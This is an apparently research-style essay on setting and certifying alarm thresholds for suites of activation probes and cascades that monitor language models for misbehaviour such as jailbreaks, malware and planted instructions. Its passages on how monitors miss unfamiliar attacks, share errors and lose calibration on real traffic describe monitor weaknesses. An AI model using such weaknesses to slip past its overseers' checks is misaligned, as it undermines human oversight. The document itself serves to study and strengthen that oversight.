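Equal shares of the error budget are a reasonable default, but some kinds of misbehaviour are more harmful or more common than others, and some probes benefit more from a larger share. Geneticists face the same problem when they expect some markers to be more likely than others to show an effect. They usually use the weighted Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each test's share by a weight. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, explain that any non-negative weights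 that average 1 keep the family-wise error rate under control. This holds for weights chosen in advance, but weights based on the results being tested need extra care.

To find the best shares, let aₖ be the false-positive rate of probe k and dₖ its detection rate, which depends on aₖ. Let vₖ be the importance of its target, meaning how often it occurs multiplied by how much harm a miss does. The operator wants to maximise

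v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_K d_K

while keeping the sum of the false-positive rates at 0.1%. Suppose that allowing one more false alarm on the malware probe would gain more weighted detection than one fewer on the lying probe would lose. Then moving that false alarm from lying to malware improves the suite at no extra cost. The operator can go on making such trades until none of them helps. At that point, the weighted detection gained per extra false alarm is the same for every probe that has a share of the budget.

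For bell-shaped curves, this rule gives a simple formula. Lowering a threshold slightly adds a thin slice of the benign curve and a thin slice of the target curve. The detection gained per extra false alarm is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the threshold. For a probe with shift s and threshold t, that ratio is

e^(s·t − s²/2)

If all targets are equally important, the ratio must be the same for every probe. Calling this common value e^c and solving for t gives

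t = s/2 + c/s

Roeder and Wasserman derive the same formula for genetic tests. The operator chooses c so that the false-positive rates add up to the budget.

Suppose two probes with shifts of 3 and 2 have equally important targets and share a false-alarm budget of 0.1%. With an equal split, both thresholds are 3.29. Allowing ten more false alarms a day on the stronger probe would raise its detection rate by about 0.22 percentage points, while allowing ten fewer on the weaker probe would lower its rate by only 0.10 points. The stronger probe should therefore get more of the budget. The gain and the loss become equal at c = 5, where ten false alarms a day change either probe's detection rate by about 0.15 points. The thresholds are then 1.5 + 5/3 = 3.17 for the stronger probe and 1 + 5/2 = 3.5 for the weaker one.

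| False-positive rates (shift 3 / shift 2) | Detection with shift 3 | Detection with shift 2 | Sum in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 0% | 46.4% | 0% | 46.4 |
| 0.05% / 0.05% | 38.6% | 9.8% | 48.4 |
| 0.077% / 0.023% | 43.4% | 6.7% | 50.1 |

The best split gives the stronger probe more than three times as much budget, but adds less than 2 points to the sum. An operator with a few probes of similar quality loses little by keeping equal shares.

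The gain is larger when many probes are weak. Suppose five of the 20 probes have a shift of 3 and the other 15 have a shift of 1. With equal shares, the detection rates add up to about 96 percentage points, of which the weak probes contribute only 3. The best split raises the sum to 147 by giving the weak probes essentially no share, so the operator could get the same result by switching them off.

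But the best probes don't necessarily need the largest shares. The next table shows the formula's results for probes of different quality, again with c = 5.

| Shift | Threshold | Best false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 0.000002% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 0.023% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 0.077% | 43% |
| 4 | 3.25 | 0.058% | 77% |
| 5 | 3.50 | 0.023% | 93% |
| 6 | 3.83 | 0.006% | 98% |

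Probes of medium quality get the largest shares of the budget because they gain the most from a lower threshold. A probe with a shift of 6 catches nearly everything at a very strict threshold, while a probe with a shift of 1 would catch only 2% of its targets even with the whole 0.1% budget. *Improving power in genome-wide association studies* describes the same pattern for genetic tests, where very weak signals are almost undetectable with or without weights. If a weak probe is meant to detect something dangerous, the developer needs to improve the probe, because extra budget will hardly help.

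Differences in importance can matter as much as differences in quality. For a target with importance v, the formula becomes t = s/2 + (c − ln v)/s. If two probes both have a shift of 3 and one target is ten times as important as the other, the best split of the 0.1% budget is about 0.095% for the more important target and 0.005% for the other. This raises total weighted detection by 12% over an equal split.

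That gain depends on judging each target's importance correctly, and both the base rate and the harm of a miss are hard to estimate. If the two targets are in fact equally important, the split above catches 16% fewer cases than an equal split.

Favouring one probe is safer in a larger suite, because the lost detection is spread over many other probes. If an operator gives one of 20 identical probes five times as large a share of the allowed false alarms as each of the others, its detection rate rises from 19% to 30%, while the others each lose about 1 point. The change is worthwhile if the favoured target is at least twice as important as each of the others. Roeder and Wasserman similarly found that a few large weights can improve detection a lot if they are right and reduce it only a little if they are wrong.

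An operator could achieve the best split with a single cut-off for all probes if each probe gave an accurate probability that its target was present. The operator would multiply each probability by the harm of missing that target and compare the result with the cut-off. But with the example's 20 equal shares, a response right at a probe's threshold has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of containing the target. Probes are unlikely to give accurate probabilities that low, because developers usually train them on data in which misbehaviour is far more common than in real traffic.

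Unequal shares also work with joint calibration. The operator divides each p-value by the probe's weight before taking the smallest, and sets the cut-off as before. A probe with a weight of 5 will have five times the false-positive rate of a probe with a weight of 1, while the suite as a whole still flags 0.1% of benign responses. If the probes overlap heavily, the rule for choosing weights should count only the false alarms that loosening a probe's threshold adds to the suite's total.

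## How much benign data the thresholds need

If 20 probes split a 0.1% false-positive budget equally, each can flag only 0.005% of benign responses, or one in 20,000. To set a probe's threshold, the operator has to find the score that only this share of benign responses exceeds, and a small sample contains hardly any responses that score that high. In a sample of 3,000 benign responses, about 30 would score above a probe's 1% threshold, but there is an 86% chance that none would score above its 0.005% threshold.

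### The smallest possible p-value

An operator can work out the p-value of a new score by comparing it with the scores of n benign calibration responses. The usual formula gives what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The added 1s count the new response. If that response is benign and comes from the same traffic as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of ranking first and getting the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). For that value to be as low as 0.005%, or 1/20,000, the operator needs at least 19,999 benign responses. With exactly 19,999, the probe can fire only on a score higher than all of theirs.

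This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues describe how much the true false-positive rate varies from one set to another. The rate's typical relative error is about 1/√m, where m is the number of calibration responses expected above the threshold. With 19,999 responses, m is 1, and the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the 0.005% target and a 14% chance of exceeding twice that. With 100,000 responses, m is 5 and the typical error is about 45%. For a joint cut-off at 0.1% on the same 100,000 responses, m is 100 and the typical error is 10%.

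The error also appears at looser thresholds. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half of them benign. In each, they chose the threshold that flagged 5% of the benign points. About half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate above 5%, and cross-validation did no better. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a similar test of a watermark detector, using 20 random splits of the same data into 200 and 800 examples. Thresholds meant to give 5% false positives gave between 2.4% and 8.6%.

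### Certifying a threshold

An operator may want to be 95% sure that the true rate is within the target. Let α be the target rate and δ the accepted chance of missing it, here 5%. The strictest threshold that the calibration data can supply is the highest benign score. That threshold is too loose only if all n calibration scores happen to miss the top α of the benign distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below δ requires

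n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Tong and colleagues derive this minimum, and Gao applies it to activation probes. The table gives the number of benign responses needed for 95% confidence.

| Target false-positive rate | Benign responses needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.005%, one probe | 59,914 |
| 0.005%, all 20 probes at once | 119,827 |

When the target α is small, the required n is close to 3/α, for the same reason that an audit of n responses that finds nothing can only rule out rates above about 3/n. In the last row, each of the 20 thresholds may have only a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of being too loose. This only doubles the required n, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

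### Why one joint cut-off needs less

Joint calibration sets a single threshold on each response's most extreme score across all the probes. That threshold can use the suite's whole false-alarm budget of 0.1%, so about 3,000 benign responses are enough to certify it. Certifying 20 separate thresholds would take 40 times as many.

It helps to have more than the minimum of 2,995 responses. With only that many, the cut-off has to be the most extreme score in the calibration set, and the true any-alarm rate will average only 0.033%, a third of the budget. A larger set allows a cut-off that some calibration responses exceed. The next table shows the results for the running example with independent probes.

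| Benign responses | Calibration responses above the cut-off | Average any-alarm rate | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 18% |

With unlimited data, the detection rate would be 19%. An operator with 3,000 benign responses gets about two thirds of that rate.

The certificate holds only if the calibration responses are independent and come from the deployment's own benign traffic. Thirty responses from one conversation are closer to one independent example than to thirty. If the operator counts alarms per conversation or per task, the 3,000 calibration examples must be conversations or tasks.

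Before setting the cut-off, the operator also has to put the probes on a common scale, using separate data. If the same 3,000 responses were used for both the p-values and the cut-off, each probe's highest-scoring response would get the same p-value, 2/3,001, because its own score is among the calibration scores. With 20 independent probes, about 20 different responses would tie as the most extreme, but the budget allows only three alarms in 3,000 responses.

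Joint calibration still needs a large data set, because converting scores accurately down to a rate of 0.005% takes at least 20,000 responses. The conversion data can be older or less representative than the data used to set the final cut-off. A poor conversion divides the budget unevenly among the probes and may reduce detections, but the any-alarm rate stays within the budget as long as the final cut-off is set using 3,000 suitable responses.

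### A clean record in calibration

Even if every threshold is raised until the calibration set produces no false alarms, the suite can still produce many on new benign data when the calibration set is small. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) gives an example. The paper is about monitoring a language model's training for signs of damage, but the same statistics apply. Wang simulated 12 independent channels, each with its own alarm, and calibrated them on only two healthy series. None of the channels raised a false alarm in calibration. On new healthy data, individual channels raised false alarms 4% to 58% of the time, and at least one channel did so 98.5% of the time.

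The ranking argument gives nearly the same result. On any given channel, a new healthy series has a 1 in 3 chance of being more extreme than both calibration series. With 12 independent channels, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (2/3)¹², or 99.2%.

Wang found the same problem in real training runs of a small model. The alarm system tracked increases and decreases in five measurements, and Wang again calibrated it on two healthy runs. It raised a false alarm on the third healthy run, whichever run Wang held out, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide.

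If an operator sets the thresholds of 20 independent probes just high enough that none of them flags any of 100 benign responses, at least one probe will flag 18% of new benign responses on average. If the operator instead fixes the thresholds first and then finds no alarms on 100 fresh benign responses, that rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A real probe suite would have more than 100 responses to work with, but also far stricter targets.

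### Gao's four tests of certified thresholds

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* is the most direct test of certified thresholds for activation probes. Gao calibrated each threshold on separate benign cases with 95% confidence and fixed it before scoring the test cases. Two of the four tasks were recognising high-stakes inputs and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The other two were the AgentDojo test of planted instructions described earlier and predicting whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task in ST-WebAgentBench.

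The table gives results for monitors that combined activations with the visible text. Each cell in the last two columns shows the false-alarm rate in the test, followed by the detection rate.

| Task | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
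| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.871 | none | none |

The AgentDojo monitor described earlier, which caught nothing at the 5% setting despite an AUROC of 0.922, was a separate one that averaged activations over the whole request. The main AgentDojo monitors caught only one or two of the 38 positive cases at that setting. At the 10% setting, they raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases.

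Gao separates three reasons a threshold can fail, each of which needs a different remedy. One is too little data, which was the problem in the browser task. It had 23 benign cases, too few to certify a threshold for either a 10% target, which needs 29, or a 5% target, which needs 59. Without a certified threshold, the monitors raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

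The refusal monitors had plenty of data, but the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped. With activations alone, the certified 5% threshold caught 72% of refusals, and an ordinary threshold, without the extra margin for certainty, caught 75%. More calibration data could therefore have raised the catch rate by only a few percentage points, and catching the rest would require a better probe.

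Gao used different user tasks for the AgentDojo calibration and test cases. At the 10% setting, the calibration data had put the activation monitor's false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases. If both sets had come from the same source, a result that bad would have had only a 0.17% chance of occurring. Collecting more cases like the calibration cases would not have fixed the mismatch.

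These tests were small, and both agent tasks used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The tests show how certified thresholds can fail, but not how often they do. Gao had also seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal tasks, so only the two agent tasks were fully planned in advance.

### Ties and near-duplicates

Many responses can share the same score, especially if a probe reports rounded probabilities. Suppose 300 of 100,000 benign responses score 1.00, the highest possible value. A probe that fires at 1.00 flags 0.3% of benign responses, three times the suite's budget, while one that fires only above 1.00 never fires. Gao's rule fires only on scores above the threshold, which keeps the certificate valid but can leave part of the budget unused. The operator can spot the problem by counting how many calibration scores equal the threshold, and can often solve it by using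 the probe's raw score before rounding.

Near-duplicates are harder to notice because they make a calibration set look larger than it is. WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, contains many automated requests built from templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. In a later, larger version of the log, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed conversations with frequently repeated text, which reduced the number of English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

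If half of a 3,000-response calibration set comes from one template, the operator has only about 1,500 independent examples, and the smallest target they can certify rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) limits this repetition by grouping prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each group.

Removing duplicates can make the alarm rate look too low if the same templates are common in live traffic. A template that makes up 2% of requests and sets off a probe every time would raise the any-alarm rate by up to 2 percentage points, yet it might appear only five times in the cleaned calibration set. The operator should set the cut-off on the cleaned data and then check the alarm rate on raw traffic.

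Duplicates between the training and calibration data cause a different error. A probe has learned to give its benign training examples low scores, so including them in the calibration set can make the threshold too low. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) removed exact and approximate matches with the probes' training data from its pool of 10,000 WildChat prompts. In Gao's refusal task, 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the official training set. When Gao repeated the test without them, detection at the 5% setting fell only from 72% to 71%.

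### Hidden misbehaviour in the calibration set

Operators usually take calibration data from ordinary traffic and assume it is benign. At the running example's base rate, 3,000 random responses have only a 3% chance of containing a real case. Other sources can be much less clean. The filtered version of the larger WildChat log leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection.

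Misbehaviour hidden in the benign data usually makes thresholds too high, because a good probe gives it high scores. The effect is largest when the operator has only the minimum amount of data. If the threshold is the highest of 3,000 scores and that score came from real malware, the suite will miss any malware that scores lower.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this on six image data sets. The detector had to find images from unfamiliar sources with a target false-positive rate of 1%, and 5% of the calibration images also came from unfamiliar sources. The table compares ways of handling those calibration images and shows how much each detects relative to leaving the calibration data unchanged.

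| Treatment of the calibration set | False-positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top 5% of scores unread | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label the top 50 scores and delete only the true outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Use perfectly clean data | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring examples without reading them also removes the benign examples that most resemble misbehaviour, which should set the threshold. Detection is higher in that row because the threshold is too low to meet the false-alarm target. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples recovered most of the lost detection and kept the false-positive rate within the target.

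Bashari and colleagues also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen images, to make a small but clean calibration set. The detector then caught nothing, because 50 examples cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

For a probe suite, reviewers could read the calibration responses with the most extreme scores and remove only confirmed misbehaviour. With 100,000 responses and a 0.1% budget, reading the top 100 takes a tenth of one day's review capacity in the running example. The reviewers must keep any odd but harmless response, because the suite will score similar responses later.

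### Calibrating on academic chat data

Researchers often calibrate probes on public collections of tidy instructions, which can differ a lot from what users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference on five jailbreak detectors across four language models. Four detectors used the model's internal signals, and the fifth used only the text. The team set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users.

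On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the 5% target. The linear probes flagged 12% to 26% of benign prompts from WildChat and a second log, ToxicChat. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most were higher. One detector also raised fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of real users' prompts, so sample size was not the main problem.

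Software assigned WildChat's benign labels, so some of these false alarms may have been real attacks. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak barely changed the results.

The loose thresholds had also made the probes look better at catching attacks. With thresholds from Dolly, the linear probes caught 77% to 95% of jailbreaks, averaged over 12 types. After recalibration on real users' prompts, they caught 40% to 71%, and only 19% to 42% at a 1% target.

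Calibrating on real conversations helps, but one chat log can be a poor substitute for another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between their two logs of real users than from Dolly, though not perfectly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found a larger gap when it replaced WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of real conversations. At a 1% threshold, a linear probe's misses rose from 270 to 326 out of 344. The LMSYS prompts were more often in English, and 28% of them contained markers for removed personal information, which may have affected the scores.

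Certified thresholds can still be more reliable than others when the data change. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a robot would fail, and certified both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. On tasks the probes had not seen, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, which is a weak guarantee but better than the 0% to 21% for earlier methods.

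The safest source of benign data is therefore the service's own recent traffic, scored by the model version that will handle future requests. An operator who has no such traffic yet can run the suite without acting on its alarms until the suite has scored enough responses. Since nearly all traffic is benign, a wrong threshold soon becomes obvious from the number of alarms.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

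An operator with too little data may try to extend the curve of benign scores past the highest one observed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers a standard way to do this. The operator picks a high score u that a reasonable number of calibration responses exceed, and fits a curve to the scores above it. For a higher score t,

P(score > t, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

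Here σ is the scale of the tail and ξ is its shape. A negative ξ means scores have an upper limit, zero means the tail falls off exponentially, and a positive ξ means it falls off more slowly than that.

The estimated threshold depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benign responses score above u, and the operator wants a false-positive rate of 0.005%. If ξ is 0, the threshold should be 5.3σ above u, but if ξ is 0.2, it should be 9.4σ above. An estimate of ξ from 100 scores has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the operator can't reliably tell these cases apart. If the operator assumes ξ is 0 when it is actually 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate will be 0.027%, more than five times the target.

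A fitted curve also can't describe a kind of response that is missing from the sample. In an earlier example, 1 in 1,000 benign responses was so odd that it set off every probe. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of these. The scores in such a sample would follow a normal curve perfectly, but a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.005% would give 0.105%, 21 times the target.

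Papers that use extreme value theory acknowledge some of these limits. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) assumes that ξ is zero or negative, because a fat tail might push the threshold too high to be useful. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method could in principle reach false-alarm rates below 1/n, where n is the number of calibration examples, but tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) states that a threshold set with extreme value theory is a fitted value and does not certify the false-alarm rate. Gao avoids extrapolation and abstains when there is too little data.

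Extrapolation is much safer as part of joint calibration. The operator can use a fitted tail to convert each probe's scores to approximate p-values, then set the joint cut-off on 3,000 fresh benign responses. If the fit is wrong, some probes will get more than their share of the false-alarm budget, but the certificate for the any-alarm rate doesn't depend on the fit.

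## Combining probes and adding a second check

When 20 independent probes split the 0.1% budget equally, each catches only 19% of its targets. Even without better probes, an operator can improve on this by having a slower, more accurate model check the flagged responses, requiring several probes to agree, or merging all the scores into one.

### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a probe that fires sends the response to a second check instead of raising an alarm. The second check, usually a language model, reads the response and determines whether to raise one. The probes can keep loose thresholds because checking a benign response again only takes some computation.

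In the running example, probes with a 1% false-positive rate escalate 18.2% of benign responses. To keep the any-alarm rate at 0.1%, the second check can flag at most 0.55% (0.1 / 18.2) of the benign responses it receives. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| False-positive rate of each probe | Responses escalated per day | Real cases escalated | Share of escalated benign responses that the second check may flag |
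|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 47% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 182,000 | 79% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 642,000 | 97% | 0.16% |

In some of the real cases, the only probe that fired was one for a different kind of misbehaviour, so the second check has to look for every kind.

Suppose the second check correctly flags 90% of the real cases passed to it. With the 1% thresholds, the cascade catches 71% of all real cases, nearly four times as many as the strict thresholds do. If reading a response costs as much as producing it, the cascade adds about 18% to the cost of running the service.

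Most alarms would still be false, with reviewers getting about 7 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. For half the alarms to be true, the second check would have to clear all but 7 of the 182,000 benign responses it processes each day.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, shows that if two stages err independently, the cascade's detection rate is the product of their detection rates, and the same holds for false-positive rates. But two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and in the extreme case the second stage adds nothing. The review recommends a second stage from a different provider, one that uses different evidence, or a fixed rule that the first model can't fake.

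In the example, if the second check repeats the probes' mistake on just 1% of the benign responses it receives, these shared errors alone cause about 1,800 false alarms a day.

### What a cascade can miss

A second check can't recover a case that the probes never escalate. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) makes this point about a system in which a language model checks the findings of a web security scanner. The combined system can't find more than the scanner does, so the model should remove false positives while losing as few true positives as possible.

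A cascade can catch far fewer attacks than its second stage would alone when the first stage hasn't been trained on that kind of attack. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades on web requests, including kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Each cascade forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic to a fast model called Jev, and escalated about 5% of benign requests overall. On its own, Jev escalated 99% of attacks of one unfamiliar kind, path traversal, which attempts to reach files that a website isn't meant to share. That fell to 79% with a text classifier called ModernBERT as the first stage, and to 19% with a simple model of short character or word sequences.

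A set of rules built without attack data did better as a first stage. With these rules, the cascade escalated at least 89% of the attacks of each unfamiliar kind. But it caught only 73% of a set of recent exploits, while Jev alone caught 98%. It caught 29% of the attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules scored most of them zero, the same as ordinary traffic. A developer should therefore test a probe suite on kinds of misbehaviour that its training data left out, even if a very capable model checks the responses it flags.

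An operator could instead have the second check read the responses that the probes cleared, and raise an alarm if either stage flags a response. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this "screening" and the ordinary cascade "confirmation". In one test, screening raised detection from 88% to 92%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3% and sent 58% of requests to the second stage. In the running example, it would send about 82%. The paper criticises an earlier implementation for reporting the detection rate of screening with the overhead of confirmation. Anyone judging a cascade should check that both figures come from the same system.

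A check that reads only the text will reject some true alarms, such as an alarm on the false denial described earlier, which had the same wording as an honest denial.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a cascade with an activation probe. It describes a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

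Their earlier cascade used a small language model as its first stage. It passed only about 10% of traffic to a larger classifier, but it had to read everything, so it accounted for 77% of the system's cost. They replaced it with a linear probe that reads every layer of the model it guards and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens. When the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange. The system then combines both scores:

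final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, or a probability of 88%, and the classifier gives −4, or 2%. The final score is −0.7, or 33%. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but a very high probe score can still make the final score high.

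The team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of it. The final step therefore flagged about 0.9% of what it received, and some of those flags may have been justified. That is close to the 0.55% required in the running example, which looks achievable, at least in one domain.

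The probe did not clearly reduce false alarms. Anthropic's original published system had refused 0.38% of traffic, but the three other systems that Cunningham and colleagues built refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, and two of those refused less than the one with the probe. The new system's gains were in efficiency and security. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

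To compare classifiers on saved jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. At that setting, the probe and an external classifier together stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did. The probe's and external classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Because the team measured this on jailbreak attempts, it is evidence that the probe and the external classifier miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise different false alarms.

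Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so an ideal classifier reading the same text could do at least as well as a probe. Probes still help because real text classifiers are far from ideal.

These results cover a single domain, so they don't show how 20 probes perform together. If an operator ran 20 such cascades for different domains and they fired independently, the probes would together escalate 68% of traffic, and the complete cascades would flag about 1%, ten times the example's budget. Each cascade would still need a share of the budget, just as each probe does.

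### The cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes on Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

These weights apply to rates, so one extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. In the running example, one point of false positives is 10,000 responses a day and ten points of misses is one real case a day, so one miss would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

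An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Raising it to 5 reduced the share of short attack prompts that the selected type of probe missed from 17% to 9%, but increased its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

Their cascade uses the probe's decision when the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends prompts with scores in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The best setting sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, and sending more made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, was no better as the second stage.

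Sending everything to the language model, Flash, did not help because Flash and the selected probe had different weaknesses. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% for the probe. But on harmless security questions that resembled attacks, Flash wrongly flagged 14%, compared with 7% for the probe.

The 14% rate should concern any operator who plans to use an off-the-shelf model as the second check, because the benign responses that probes escalate are likely to include many of these lookalikes. If all of the example's escalated responses were like them, Flash would raise about 25,600 false alarms a day. It would meet the budget only if lookalikes made up less than 4% of the benign responses it checked, even if it correctly cleared all the others. Newer models may do better, and Anthropic trained its second stage for the task, while Google did not train Flash for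 it.

When very high probe scores skip the second check, the false alarms among them also use up part of the budget. With 20 probes, the false alarms from scores above any probe's upper threshold and those the language model raises must together stay within 0.1%.

### Requiring several probes to agree

An operator can avoid the cost of a language model by raising an alarm only when at least two probes fire. With K independent probes that each have a false-positive rate of p, the share of benign responses on which this happens is

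1 − (1 − p)ᴷ − K·p·(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹

If at least two of 20 independent probes must fire to raise an alarm, and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined false-positive rate is 1.7%, compared with 18.2% when one probe is enough. That is still about 17,000 false alarms a day. To meet the 0.1% budget, each probe's false-positive rate has to fall to 0.23%, which is 46 times the 0.005% allowed when any one probe can raise an alarm.

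Requiring two probes to agree allows looser thresholds, but it doesn't help with misbehaviour that only one probe detects. In the example, the malware probe would fire on 57% of malware, but another probe would also have to fire by accident on the same response. This method therefore catches 2.5% of malware, compared with 19% for strict thresholds. If two probes each respond to the behaviour as strongly as the example's probes do to their own targets, both methods catch 34%. With three such probes, requiring two to agree catches 61% and strict thresholds catch 46%.

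Requiring probes to agree works less well when their false alarms overlap. If each probe has a 1% false-alarm rate and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, at least one probe fires on only 10.5% of benign responses, but at least two fire on 4.1%, more than twice the rate for independent probes. An odd text that sets off the whole suite will raise an alarm under any agreement rule. The operator should measure how often two probes fire together on benign traffic before relying on the formula.

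### Rules over harmless concepts

Requiring probes to agree works better when the developer designs them for it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained one small network to recognise 23 concepts in a model's activations. Most are harmless or ambiguous on their own, such as taxation, creating content, or telling someone to click on something. Nine logical rules combine these concepts to detect kinds of misuse. The rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. The rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content, together with an instruction to click, an instruction to provide something, or a mention of personal information.

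Neither taxation nor threats could serve as an alarm alone, because both come up in benign conversations. If taxation came up in 1% of those conversations and threats in 10%, and the two were independent, the tax-scam rule, which requires both, would fire on only 0.1%.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared the rules with a classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, they used 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table shows the false-positive rates with Mistral-7B, an open-weight model.

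| Kind of misuse | Classifier trained on misuse | GAVEL's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Attacks on databases | 3% | 0% |
| Encouraging delusions | 7% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 3% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 12% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 0% |
| Tax scams | 1% | 2% |
| Romance scams | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 0% | 0% |

The rules still caught more than 90% of misuse on average. The biggest improvement was for phishing, where the classifier had probably learned features that harmless messages share. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the conversations, and 500 per category are too few to show that a rule meets a 0.1% budget. In another of the paper's tests, which compared sources of activations, the chosen source had false-positive rates of 9% for racism and 14% for shopping scams, so the rates of zero may depend on the exact settings.

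The advantage disappeared on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a large set of chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% from DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues. The classifier trained on misuse flagged 3% from UltraChat and 0% from DialogSum.

Any one of the nine rules can raise an alarm, so they are themselves a suite joined by "or". Nine independent rules with a false-positive rate of 1% each would together flag 8.6% of benign conversations, about the same as GAVEL's rate on UltraChat. The experiments also typically looked for concepts anywhere in a conversation, so a threat in one message and a mention of tax in another could satisfy a rule. Some rules are very broad. The one for election propaganda requires only that a conversation involve creating content and electoral politics, which would cover a student's essay about an election.

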